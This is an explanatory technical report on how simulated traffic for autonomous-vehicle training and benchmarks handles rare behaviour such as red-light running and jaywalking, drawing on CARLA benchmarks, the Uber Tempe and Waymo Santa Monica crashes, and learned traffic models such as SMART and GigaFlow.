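The policy trained with the adversary passed more often in every setting, and its advantage was largest where misbehaviour was most common. It was also slower. With cars speeding by 50%, it averaged 16.2 seconds to cross, compared with 10.3 for the other policy, because it had learned to let aggressive drivers go first.

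Ren and colleagues tested only speeding and wrong-lane driving, so their results are at best indirect evidence about red-light running. The training may still have covered that case, since 0.8 m every tenth of a second is 8 m/s, enough to move a waiting car over its stop line and into the junction within the 2.5-second forecast.

### What the CARLA benchmarks measure

Test designers can script sudden stops and traffic violations. In *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, Parashar and Fan (2026) let the other car brake suddenly, accelerate and then brake, or follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). The CARLA Leaderboard, a public benchmark of simulated routes with staged incidents, includes both a lead car that brakes and a car that runs a red light. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025) shows that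 neither scenario is quite what its name suggests.

The braking leader starts 25 m ahead of the ego vehicle, drives at 10 m/s and brakes as hard as it can 20 m before a junction. If the ego vehicle matches that speed and keeps the 25 m gap, it can take half a second to react and still stop by braking at a comfortable 1.9 m/s², even if the leader brakes at 8 m/s². The test is therefore demanding only for a policy that has reduced the gap. The leader also stops shortly before a junction, where slowing traffic is to be expected.

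To create a red-light runner, the simulator turns the lights green for both the ego vehicle and the side road, and ordinary CARLA traffic then crosses the ego vehicle's path. But the crossing car is obeying its signal, so it behaves like any car at a green light. It does not speed up to beat the amber or brake too late, as a real red-light runner might.

Jaeger and colleagues report that other cars running red lights are one of two situations behind most of the infractions by their reinforcement-learning policy, CaRL, in the CARLA simulator. In their example, a car that does not react to others runs a red light at high speed and hits CaRL's vehicle from behind. CaRL's vehicle accelerates to get out of the way, but too slowly. A faster response might have helped, though a human driver hit from behind by a speeding car would not usually be blamed.

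Published scores seldom isolate either behaviour. *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (2025) describes a Leaderboard category that groups red-light runners with other conflicts during turns at junctions. Bench2Drive, a newer CARLA benchmark, has finer categories. According to *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026), it has 220 routes of about 150 m, each with one dangerous situation. The 44 types of situation average five routes each, so one failure changes the success rate for a type by about 20 percentage points.

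Overall scores on Bench2Drive are now close to the maximum. *ROSE-Drive* (2026), which adds a supervising software layer to existing driving models, reports a driving score of 97.7 out of 100. Such scores do not necessarily show that the models can handle unfamiliar behaviour. The collision-aware paper warns that the test towns also appear in training and compares Bench2Drive to a "training" benchmark.

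On routes held out from development, AutoMoT, one of the models used in *ROSE-Drive*, scored 97.6 on one version of Bench2Drive without the supervising layer, but only 79.5 on Fail2Drive, a benchmark of rare conditions. Adding the layer raised the Fail2Drive score to 91.8. Rare conditions do not necessarily involve rare behaviour by other drivers, so the drop between benchmarks does not directly measure the behaviour gap.

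The closest current figure for hard braking is Bench2Drive's emergency-braking score. In *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a driving model called TFv6 scored 91.66%. The paper's method, which picks a speed by predicting its consequences, lowered that score to 75.00% but raised the score of an older model, UniAD, by 46.7 points. The TFv6 percentages are consistent with 55 and 45 successes on 60 routes. At five routes per type, 60 routes would cover about twelve types of hazard, so the score does not separately measure how often a model hits a braking vehicle ahead or one running a red light.

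### Which collisions a better policy could avoid

A test that no driver could pass cannot distinguish a good policy from a bad one. For the junction example, the boundary is easy to calculate. Let W be the warning time, τ the reaction time, b the braking and v the speed. If both cars would reach the crossing point together, the ego vehicle is a distance vW away when the other car appears, and it can stop in time if

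vτ + v²/(2b) ≤ vW, or v ≤ 2b(W − τ)

With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 7 m/s², this gives the following limits.

| Warning time | Highest speed from which the ego vehicle can stop | Outcome at 12 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 s | 21 m/s | A prompt response is enough |
| 1.5 s | 14 m/s | A prompt response is just enough |
| 1.0 s | 7 m/s | Avoidable only by slowing before the car appears |
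| 0.5 s | None | Braking cannot prevent the collision |

With one second of warning, an ego vehicle that arrives at 12 m/s and brakes promptly still hits the crossing car at about 7.7 m/s. Its emergency response is not at fault, but a policy that slowed to 7 m/s at junctions with a blocked view would have stopped in time. Slowing down is worth the lost time only if people run the light often enough. Steering, or slowing just enough to pass behind the other car, can avoid some collisions that the formula predicts.

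Following another vehicle has a similar limit. If the leader crashes into a stationary lorry, it stops almost at once, and the ego vehicle in the first example needs the full 35 m to react and brake from 20 m/s. With a gap of 10 m, it could not avoid a collision however quickly it reacted.

Scripted tests do not always stay within these limits. *Scenario Orchestration for Closed-loop Policy Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) counts a red-light test as properly staged if, among other things, the violator has been in view for at least half a second and the time to collision is at most three seconds. A policy that takes half a second to react would have no time to brake if the time to collision were near the low end of that range. The paper therefore also examines how solvability changes as the time to collision varies from 0 to 2 seconds in a left-turn scenario.

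Another approach is to run an expert program in the same scene. In *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026), the expert is given the positions of every other vehicle over the next few moments. It brakes if something is about to hit it from the front or side, and accelerates if the danger comes from behind and the road ahead is clear. If the expert gets through without crashing, the collision was physically avoidable, though perhaps only with knowledge of the future that no real driver has. If it crashes, a driver who steered might still have escaped, because the expert's emergency response uses only braking and acceleration.

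Real crash records rarely contain enough detail for either method. Parashar and Fan include a narrative, dated April 2025, of a vehicle driving straight through a junction on green at about 25 mph (11 m/s). A car from the cross street turned left into its lane, presumably against a red light. The vehicle braked but still hit the other car's right side. The narrative does not record how far away the other car was when it began to turn or when the braking started, so it cannot show whether an earlier response would have prevented the crash, let alone whether the vehicle's training was at fault.

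## Pedestrians who cross where the model does not expect them

A pedestrian can stop or turn round within a step, so their path stays uncertain until they are almost in front of the policy's vehicle, whereas a car's path is predictable once it is too close to a red light to stop at the line. Someone walking towards the kerb may be about to cross or wait, and a policy cannot brake for everyone who does this, just as it cannot brake for every car nearing a junction.

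Pedestrians are also easier to miss, because a parked SUV can hide a child completely. Many people wait if an approaching car keeps its speed and step out if it slows, so the ego vehicle's actions change the behaviour its model has to predict.

*Modeling Interactions of Autonomous Vehicles and Pedestrians with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Trumpp, Bayerlein and Gesbert, 2021) studied how a car and a pedestrian interact at a simulated unmarked crossing. It compared a pedestrian who followed a fixed strategy with one who, like the car, learned by trial and error. The car avoided every collision in most of the conditions tested. But a learning pedestrian behaves in whatever way its reward encourages, which complicates the results of a larger 2026 study.

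### The speed chosen before anyone is visible

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, 2 m from the ego vehicle's path, and walks toward the path at 1.5 m/s. They enter it 1.3 seconds later. The ego vehicle reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s². From 11 m/s (40 km/h), it covers 5.5 m while reacting and 8.6 m while braking, so it needs about 14.1 m to stop. From 7 m/s (25 km/h), it needs 7 m.

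In the worst case, a vehicle that did not brake would reach the pedestrian's line just as the pedestrian entered its path. At 11 m/s, the ego vehicle is 14.7 m away when the pedestrian appears and stops with only half a metre to spare, so slightly worse conditions could cause a collision. At 7 m/s, it is 9.3 m away and stops with 2.3 m to spare.

| Situation | Warning time | Ego vehicle at 11 m/s | Ego vehicle at 7 m/s |
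|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 1.33 s | Stops 0.5 m short | Stops 2.3 m short |
| Reaction takes 0.8 s | 1.33 s | Hits at 6.2 m/s | Stops 0.2 m short |
| Pedestrian emerges 1.5 m from the path | 1.0 s | Hits at 6.6 m/s | Stops just in time |
| Pedestrian runs at 2.5 m/s | 0.8 s | Hits at 8.6 m/s | Hits at 4.4 m/s |

In every row, the ego vehicle brakes as hard as it can as soon as it has reacted. The two columns differ only in its speed while the road still looked empty. The vehicle could stop in time for the running pedestrian only if that speed were 4.2 m/s or less.

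Slowing from 11 to 7 m/s along 100 m of parked cars adds about five seconds to the trip. If simulated pedestrians stay on the pavement until they reach a marked crossing, slowing down brings no benefit, and reinforcement learning will favour the higher speed.

Adding jaywalkers (people who cross away from a marked crossing) to a simulator may not be enough to teach a policy to slow down beside parked vehicles. Some simulators give the policy the position of everyone nearby, which could include a person behind a van. The policy could then brake for someone that real sensors would not yet detect, and would have no reason to slow down when nobody is there. To reward slowing down beside parked vehicles, a simulator must let people step out from behind them and hide those people from the policy until they do.

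### Training a car and its pedestrians together

In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving Under Pedestrian Behavioral Uncertainty* (2026), Aryan, Raghupathruni and colleagues trained a car and 12 pedestrians together in simulation. The map is 120 m square and has two junctions and six crosswalks. The car's top speed is 8.33 m/s (30 km/h).

A learned policy controls when each pedestrian goes or waits. Each time the policy selects "go", the pedestrian jaywalks with probability 0.25τ. The pedestrian's tendency to jaywalk, τ, takes a random value between 0 and 1 at the start of each drive, and the car cannot observe it. The average probability is therefore 12.5%. In testing, jaywalking made up 13% of crossings, which reflects this setting and is not an estimate for real streets.

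Jaywalkers were involved in 62% of collisions. If all the other collisions involved people on crosswalks, a jaywalker was about 11 times as likely to be hit per crossing. The car barely slowed for jaywalkers. Within 3 m of one, it averaged 8.08 m/s, or 97% of its top speed, compared with 5.43 m/s near crosswalk users. It began braking an average of 3.4 seconds after a jaywalker entered the road, although that average may include jaywalkers who were still far away.

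Aryan and colleagues interpret the speed difference as a sign that the car did not anticipate jaywalkers. Some of the difference may reflect where people cross. Crosswalks are often at junctions, where a car slows to turn anyway, while a jaywalker can step out on a straight stretch. Measuring the car's speed at the same places with nobody nearby would help separate the two effects. As far as the paper describes it, the simulated world also has no parked cars, so the experiment tests how the car responds when it doesn't know a pedestrian's intentions, but not when parked cars block its view of the pedestrian.

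Another result makes the 62% figure harder to interpret. The team varied the jaywalking rate and measured how often the car collided with anyone.

| Share of crossings that are jaywalking | Drives with a collision |
|---|---|
| 0% | 15% |
| 5% | 15% |
| 13% | 16% |
| 30% | 18% |
| 50% | 28% |

The car hit jaywalkers in 62% of collisions, but this is weak evidence about how many collisions jaywalking added. If jaywalking had caused 62% of collisions, removing it should have reduced the collision rate from 16% to about 7%, even with the former jaywalkers using crosswalks. The rate fell only to 15%, and Aryan and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

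### How much of the improvement came from polite pedestrians

The study's main claim is that training the car and pedestrians together reduced collisions by 30%. The comparison car, trained alone among scripted pedestrians who never waited, collided in 20% of 500 test drives. The jointly trained car, tested with the pedestrians it had trained with, collided in 14% of its test drives. Aryan and colleagues also tested each car with the other kind of pedestrian.

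| | Pedestrians who never wait | Pedestrians who learned to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Car trained alone | 20% | 16% |
| Car trained with the pedestrians | 16% | 14% |

Replacing only the pedestrians reduced collisions from 20% to 16%, although the car drove no better. Among pedestrians who never wait, replacing only the car also reduced collisions from 20% to 16%. This second reduction is a better estimate of what the car learned. If the drives are treated as independent samples, it is less than two standard errors, so chance could account for some of it.

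The simulated pedestrians' reward directly encouraged them to wait, though the paper describes this behaviour as emergent. They lost 25 points for a collision and gained 0.3 for waiting near a fast-approaching car. Real people also want to avoid being hit, but someone who runs into the road may not have seen the car, or may expect it to stop. A simulated pedestrian who always knows where the car is cannot run into the road without having noticed it.

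The jointly trained car showed little sign of having learned to rely on considerate pedestrians, in the way that a policy can come to rely on IDM cars that always brake. Its collision rate rose only from 14% to 16% when the pedestrians stopped waiting, and it still reached its goal in 76% of drives, compared with 65% for the car trained alone. Both cars were tested on the map they had trained on, so these results do not show how either would cope with an unfamiliar street. Aryan and colleagues present joint training as a way to generate test scenarios and do not claim that real pedestrians behave like theirs.

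### Tempe, 2018

An assumption about where people cross can enter a driving system without any simulated training, as a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows. On the night of 18 March, an Uber test vehicle, a Volvo SUV, was driving itself at about 44 mph (20 m/s) when it hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across an avenue. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet (116 m) away.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives a detailed timeline of how the software interpreted what it detected.

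| Time before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the lane beside the SUV's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately nowhere and along that lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along that lane |
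| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Nowhere, though partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | Into the SUV's path |

The software predicted an object's movement from its past positions and from a goal that depended on its type. It normally assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a lane the goal of continuing along that lane, but it gave an unknown object no goal and treated it as stationary. Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded her past positions, so it kept losing the evidence that she was walking steadily across the road.

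According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software assigned pedestrians an explicit goal only when they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could still predict a crossing from a person's speed and direction, but only if it consistently classified them as a pedestrian, and it never classified this woman as one. The NTSB attributes both the misclassification and the wrong prediction to her crossing away from a crosswalk, because "the system design did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

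When the software detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, other design choices prevented it from braking hard. It suppressed braking for one second to guard against false alarms. It also limited braking to 7 m/s², and if that could not prevent a collision, it would sound an alert and slow gradually. The SUV was still travelling at 39 mph (17 m/s) when it hit her.

The SUV was about 22 m away 1.2 seconds before impact. Braking immediately at 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed to about 8 m/s, ignoring the time the brakes take to reach full force. If the system had made the prediction 3.9 seconds before impact, when the SUV was 74 m away, the SUV could have stopped without braking that hard, at about 3 m/s² after a half-second reaction.

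Simulations by Uber and Volvo suggest that the crash was avoidable. Uber reran the event with software from September 2018, which could predict that a pedestrian might cross between crosswalks. In the simulation, the SUV began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and did not hit the woman. Volvo simulated its factory emergency-braking system, which Uber's software had switched off, with 20 variations of her movement. The SUV avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, although Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

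The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors. The software did not respond in time because of a hand-written assumption and a perception failure. None of the NTSB's findings concerns simulated training traffic, and more varied training would not have restored the past positions that the software deleted.

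Uber knew about jaywalkers and used moving dummies to train its test operators to watch for them. The operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers while the vehicles drove themselves. In a one-day count after the crash, the city recorded 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists along about 500 feet of the avenue, where there was no pavement. The count does not show how many crossed the road, and a nearby music event may have raised it. Crash records for that stretch listed no pedestrian injuries in the previous ten years, so they would not have revealed the risk on their own.

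### Santa Monica, 2026

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi with nobody on board hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She reported minor injuries. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account based partly on video, describes five cars queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth car and crossed quickly between it and a large SUV in front. The robotaxi, travelling at 17 mph (7.6 m/s), braked but struck her near its front-right headlight.

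Waymo said in a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026) that the vehicle had slowed to under 6 mph before contact. It also said that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. The Robot Report, a trade publication, noted this was difficult to verify because Waymo had not released video of the collision.

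If both the robotaxi and the human would have braked at 7 m/s², the difference between 6 and 14 mph corresponds to braking about 0.3 seconds earlier. That would be a real advantage, but the human in the comparison is in "this same situation", presumably at the same approach speed, so the comparison does not show whether a careful driver would have been travelling at 17 mph beside a queue of cars outside a school.

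Driving 2 mph slower could have prevented the collision. With the half-second reaction used above, a vehicle travelling at 17 mph takes about 7.9 m to stop, and one that hits at 6 mph needed about another half metre. From 15 mph, the vehicle would have stopped in 6.6 m, almost a metre before reaching the girl. She had also come from the vehicle's left and was hit near its right headlight, so a slightly later arrival might have let her clear its path. These estimates rely on Waymo's figure for the impact speed and on assumed braking, and are not a reconstruction of the crash.

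The robotaxi was within the speed limit in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet (12 m) past the end of a 15 mph zone. But a speed within the limit can still be unsuitable. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, opened an investigation on 28 January. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the investigation will examine whether the vehicle "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, and how the system is intended to behave in and around school zones.

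Neither the NTSB nor NHTSA has published a conclusion from its investigation. The NTSB's preliminary account, released on 3 March 2026, does not determine the probable cause. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story dated 9 November, mentions NHTSA's investigation of the collision but reports no outcome. The new inquiry in its headline is a separate one into Waymo vehicles passing stopped school buses.

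The published evidence does not establish a training gap. If Waymo's account is accurate, the system detected the girl and braked promptly, so perception was probably not the main problem. The vehicle had too little time to avoid contact by braking from 17 mph, but a lower approach speed might have prevented the collision. The approach speed could have come from a learned policy, a hand-written rule or both. NHTSA asked Waymo how its vehicles identify school zones and groups of children, and asked it to explain the decisions that led to the collision, but the answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply.

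## Traffic learned from recordings and from self-play

A developer who writes traffic rules by hand has to think of every violation and choose how often it happens. A traffic model can instead learn how road users move. SMART learns by copying recordings, and GigaFlow learns by trial and error among many copies of one policy. All results in this section come from simulation, although many simulated scenes start from recordings of real traffic.

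### Cutting motion into tokens

*SMART* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) predicts traffic the way a language model predicts text, by choosing the next movement from a fixed vocabulary. To build the vocabulary, it cuts recorded paths into half-second pieces, groups similar pieces and keeps one example of each group as a "token". One token might mean "7 m forward, turning slightly left". The version that Hagedorn and colleagues put into nuPlan has 1,024 motion tokens.

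Each recorded path then becomes a sequence of tokens, each chosen because it ends closest to where the road user actually went. The road is also divided into tokens, each no more than 5 m long. For each road user, a neural network with 7 million parameters combines that road user's past tokens, the nearby road and the other road users within 50 m, then assigns a probability to every possible next token.

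Training adjusts the network to make the recorded tokens more probable. The loss for one agent is

loss = −Σ log p(recorded token | scene so far)

A recorded token with a predicted probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to this sum, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. Hagedorn and colleagues trained their version on 150,000 nuPlan scenes, which took four days on one Nvidia H200 processor.

To simulate traffic, the network picks a token for every agent, the simulator moves all the agents, and their new positions become part of the scene for the next choice. This loop is called a rollout, and eight seconds of traffic take 16 rounds. Each agent's choice depends on what the others have just done, so the agents can respond to the ego vehicle, including when it is in another lane.

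### Drift and its correction

The network predicts from recorded history in training but from its own earlier output in a rollout. If each choice puts a car 0.1 m too far to the left, the car is 1.6 m off after eight seconds and may be straddling the lane marking. Few recordings show a car in that position, so the next choice is likely to be worse. The same distribution shift affects planners trained by imitation, but here every car drifts and reacts to the others' drift.

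Wu and colleagues reduce the problem by adding noise. When converting a recording into tokens, they sometimes replace the best-matching token with a similar one, then choose the next token to follow on from the slightly wrong position this produces. The training data then contain small errors followed by corrections.

Closed-loop fine-tuning trains the model on its own errors instead of random ones. After ordinary training, the model simulates a recorded scene. If a simulated car ends up, say, 0.4 m to the left of its recorded path, fine-tuning raises the probability of the token that would bring it back. This fails if the car has made a different decision, such as turning where the recorded driver went straight, because no sensible half-second movement leads back from there. The CAT-K method avoids most such cases by choosing, at each step of the rollout, whichever of the K most probable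 tokens ends closest to the recording.

The correction keeps simulated traffic close to the recorded traffic. It does nothing to add behaviour that the recordings lack.

### What the realism score measures

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge is the main public contest for such models. Each model receives 1.1 seconds of a recorded scene and has to simulate the next eight seconds for up to 128 road users. The score depends on how probable the recorded behaviour is among the model's simulations. For example, if a car reaches roughly its recorded speed in 30 of 100 simulations, the model scores about 0.3 for that speed.

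*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) lists the nine measures used in the contest's 2023 edition. Four concern kinematics (speed, acceleration, angular speed and angular acceleration), three concern interaction (distance to the nearest object, collisions and time to collision), and two concern the road (distance to its edge and leaving it). The overall score is a weighted combination of all nine.

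| Traffic | Realism score, 2023 edition |
|---|---|
| The recording itself | 0.722 |
| SMART | 0.659 |
| GigaFlow | 0.619 |
| Every road user stands still | 0.501 |
| Every road user continues in a straight line | 0.324 |

Traffic that never moves scores 0.501, about 70% of the recording's score. Stationary cars seldom hit anything or leave the road, and they score 0.947 on collisions alone. A difference of a few hundredths between two models can therefore mean that they really do drive differently.

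SMART led the 2024 contest. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, June 2026) still treated a version of SMART with CAT-K fine-tuning as the state of the art in imitation, and measured its realism at 0.755. The recording itself scored lower than that in the 2023 edition, so the two figures evidently come from different versions of the metric.

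None of the nine measures in the 2023 edition concerns traffic lights. Adding one would make little difference to the score of a model whose cars never run a red light. If drivers ran red lights at the 0.14% rate reported for motorists in Changsha, the model would still match their behaviour on 99.86% of approaches.

### How the violations disappear

Violations are lost at three stages, starting with the recordings. The full Waymo training set covers about 52 days of driving, nearly as much as nuPlan. By the earlier estimate, the recording vehicle would encounter only about 105 red-light runners in that time. SMART learns from every vehicle in a scene, so its training data may include several times as many, but they are still a tiny share of the total.

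Training does little to make that share accurate. In principle, the loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the recorded frequencies, so a perfect model would run red lights as often as people do. But making red-light running ten times too rare, at 0.014%, raises the average loss per approach by only about 0.002. Guessing at random among 1,024 tokens gives a loss of 6.9 per token, so training can reduce the loss far more by improving ordinary driving.

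The last stage is choosing a token. In a simple example, a car approaches a red light at 15 m/s and every half-second either keeps its speed or starts to brake. Real drivers might behave as follows.

| Distance to the line | Share of those still at full speed who keep going | Share of all drivers still at full speed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 45 m | 40% | 40% |
| 37.5 m | 25% | 10% |
| 30 m | 10% | 1% |
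| 22.5 m | 14% | 0.14% |

After the last choice, the car is 15 m from the line and would need to brake at 7.5 m/s² to stop, so it is almost certain to run the light. If the simulator draws each choice at random with these probabilities, 0.14% of cars run the light. If it always takes the most probable choice, every car starts to brake at 45 m, because 60% of drivers do. Hagedorn and colleagues ran SMART the second way, which removes the violations no matter how well the model has learned them.

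### Simulated crashes that no driver would have

Learned traffic contains collisions, but we can learn little about human error from most of them. When Cornelisse and colleagues let the fine-tuned SMART control every agent in nine-second scenes, the collision rate was 6.1%. Even on the generous assumptions that this is the share of scenes with a collision and that each scene has 32 cars moving at 10 m/s, there is one collision per 47 km driven. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite a human rate of one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco, so nearly all of the simulated collisions must be errors by the model.

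Recordings can also contain collisions that never happened. By the contest's measure, 29.9% of recorded pedestrians are in a collision at some point, presumably because the boxes that mark people walking side by side overlap. The score rewards agreement with the recording, so reproducing these collisions raises a model's score.

If a simulated crash results from a human-like error, the seconds before it should show a plausible human cause. For example, a driver who has not noticed a red light holds a steady speed and then brakes late and hard. A car that slides sideways into the car beside it on a straight road has probably drifted because small position errors accumulated in the simulation. One way to check is to restart the scene shortly before the crash with the cars moved back to their recorded positions. If the crash no longer happens, accumulated error is the likely cause.

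The distinction matters for training because an ego vehicle that learns among cars that slide sideways may learn to keep its distance from them. That would help little with a driver who has missed a red light.

### GigaFlow

GigaFlow uses no recordings of human driving. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple place between 1 and 150 agents at random on a map and give each one a destination. The maps are 128 distorted versions of eight road layouts from CARLA. One neural network controls every car, cyclist and pedestrian, and learns from all of their experience at once.

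The agents behave differently because each has its own reward. At the start of an episode, the simulator draws a separate set of weights for each agent:

- The basic penalty for a collision is between 0 and 3, with an extra amount that grows with speed.
- The penalty for crossing a stop line at red is between 0 and 1.
- The penalty for harsh acceleration or braking is between 0 and 0.1.

An agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal. The network takes the agent's own reward weights as an input, a technique called reward conditioning, so it can learn to drive recklessly when the collision penalty is low and carefully when it is high. It does not receive other agents' weights. Two approaching cars can look identical even if one has a high penalty for running a red light and the other has little or none, so the policy has to allow for both.

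The range of red-light penalty weights determines how many drivers run lights. Each training step lasts 0.3 seconds and makes later reward worth 0.1% less, so waiting ten seconds at a light reduces the value of all later reward by about 3.2%. An agent that still expects 2 units of reward loses about 0.065 by waiting. The penalty is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across agents, so about 6.5% of them have a penalty below 0.065 and would gain by crossing, provided the junction is clear. With a 60-second wait, the same calculation gives 36%. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cap red lights at ten seconds so that agents with a substantial penalty never learn to run them. They report that some agents are likely to run lights but do not give a rate. The 6.5% is only a rough estimate for the longest waits.

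GigaFlow also includes two kinds of erratic driver that the IDM cannot produce. Up to 5% of agents occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply at arbitrary moments. The network's input does not indicate when it is controlling such an agent. The simulator leaves these agents' experience out of training, so the policy learns to cope with them without learning to imitate them.

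Each traffic light runs on its own random timing, so crossing directions can be green at the same time. The simulator also removes a fifth of individual lights and turns all lights off in a fifth of episodes.

A full run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. It costs less than $8,000 at the quoted price of under $5 per million km. Training discards about 80% of the samples, those whose result almost exactly matched the network's prediction. This more than doubled the training speed and produced a better policy, which fits Liu and Feng's argument that uninformative samples mainly add noise.

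### How well the GigaFlow policy transfers

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one policy on three benchmarks without further training. It scored 93.8 on nuPlan's Val14, compared with 92.2 for the best earlier planner they list. On CARLA it scored between 92 and 99, beating the best earlier hand-designed driver, which scored between 83 and 92 in the same set-up. The 1.6-point margin on nuPlan is small, since two teams' measurements of the same planner on Val14 have differed by more than two points. The CARLA margins are more convincing, especially the nine-point margin on the longest routes.

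The policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenes. The team attributes nine to faulty starting positions or sensor noise and four to replayed pedestrians who walked into the vehicle. The other two happened because another vehicle ran a red light. Training among vehicles that run red lights evidently did not always make the policy safe from them, although nuPlan infers its light states from recordings and sometimes gets them wrong.

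In CARLA, 20% of the infractions came from pedestrians or cyclists who darted into the road. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that preventing these would require drastic overfitting to the test. That may be true of some, but a vehicle can avoid some such collisions by slowing down before anyone appears, and the published analysis does not include the vehicle's speed in these cases.

In simulation, the policy averaged more than 3 million km between incidents, while the paper puts the human average at 829,000 km per police-reported crash. For this test, the team gave every driver cautious weights, removed the random disturbances to vehicle movement and restored CARLA's ordinary traffic lights. The figure therefore measures how rarely careful copies of the policy hit one another, and is not an estimate of how the policy would do among people. The team warns that claims about real driving would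 need further work on transfer from simulation.

*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that a driving policy learned through self-play transferred to real-world observations after a light adaptation of the perception software. This narrows the gap between simulated and real sensor data but does not show how people would respond to the vehicle.

Other groups can now train on a similar scale with PufferDrive, an open simulator that Distelzweig and colleagues measured as running about 9,000 times as fast as nuPlan. Sisask and colleagues used it to train policies with GigaFlow's method on their map of Tartu. Training took eight to ten days on one processor, but the policies scored only 17 to 30 on the CARLA benchmarks. Much of the shortfall came from differences in how PufferDrive and CARLA define red-light and stop-sign violations. The low scores therefore do not refute GigaFlow's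 result, though they suggest that it depends on many details besides scale.

Their measurements also show that random weights produce less variety than the range of weights suggests, because only a small minority of drivers, at the low end of the range, are reckless. Vehicles with a very low penalty for hitting the road edge hit it more often, but above a quarter of the maximum penalty, the weight made no visible difference. Pairs in which both drivers had a weight below 0.1 made up 1% of all pairs but accounted for 8% of collisions between vehicles.

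### Random settings for rule-based traffic

A developer can apply the same idea to the IDM without training anything. The simulator draws each car's desired time gap from a range such as 0.5 to 2.5 seconds, instead of using 1.5 seconds for every car. It can also vary desired speed, acceleration and comfortable braking. The ego vehicle's policy cannot observe these settings, so it has to work for all of them.

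At 20 m/s, with a desired speed of 30 m/s and the other settings at their normal values, a car with a time gap of 0.5 seconds follows at about 13 m and one with a time gap of 2.5 seconds at about 58 m. A policy trained in traffic with this range of drivers cannot learn to rely on one particular gap, as it could if every driver were the same. The range should be wider than the 20% variation that Kesting and colleagues proposed, because real drivers vary by more than that.

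Random settings change how a car follows its rules, but every car still brakes for the vehicle ahead without delay, ignores vehicles alongside it and stops at red. To produce a red-light runner, the developer has to add a separate setting, such as CARLA's chance of ignoring a light, and draw that at random for each car as well. GigaFlow's agents learn when running a light increases their reward, but in rule-based traffic the developer also has to decide how the violator drives.

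### Tying self-play to human driving

Self-play can settle on habits that work among copies of a policy but would surprise people. In Sisask and colleagues' 63 stop-line scenes, one vehicle approached a junction or roundabout on a main road and the other on a side road. The vehicle on the main road gave way in 59% of them. At crosswalks, their policy stopped for only 14% of pedestrians already walking across, and more often drove over the crosswalk just behind them. No one was hit, but few pedestrians would expect this. More generally, Distelzweig and colleagues found that plain self-play overfits to its training partners.

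Several projects therefore use human data to keep self-play close to human habits. *SPACeR* (2025) uses a large token model of human driving to reward human-like movement. Cornelisse and colleagues asked how little data would be enough. They first trained a small network, the anchor, to copy up to 30 hours of recorded driving. They then trained a policy by self-play with a simple reward: +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. An extra term penalises the policy for departing from the anchor:

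total loss = self-play loss + λ × D(anchor, policy)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and λ sets the anchor's strength. The team tested the policies on 10,000 unseen Waymo scenes in which all other road users replayed their recorded movements.

| Human driving used | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
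| None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| SMART, full dataset | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% |

Thirty minutes of driving reduced at-fault collisions by two thirds. Severe impacts, in which a vehicle's speed changed by more than 15 mph, fell from about 50 with the unanchored policy to 1 with an anchored one. Training took 15 hours on a single consumer graphics card.

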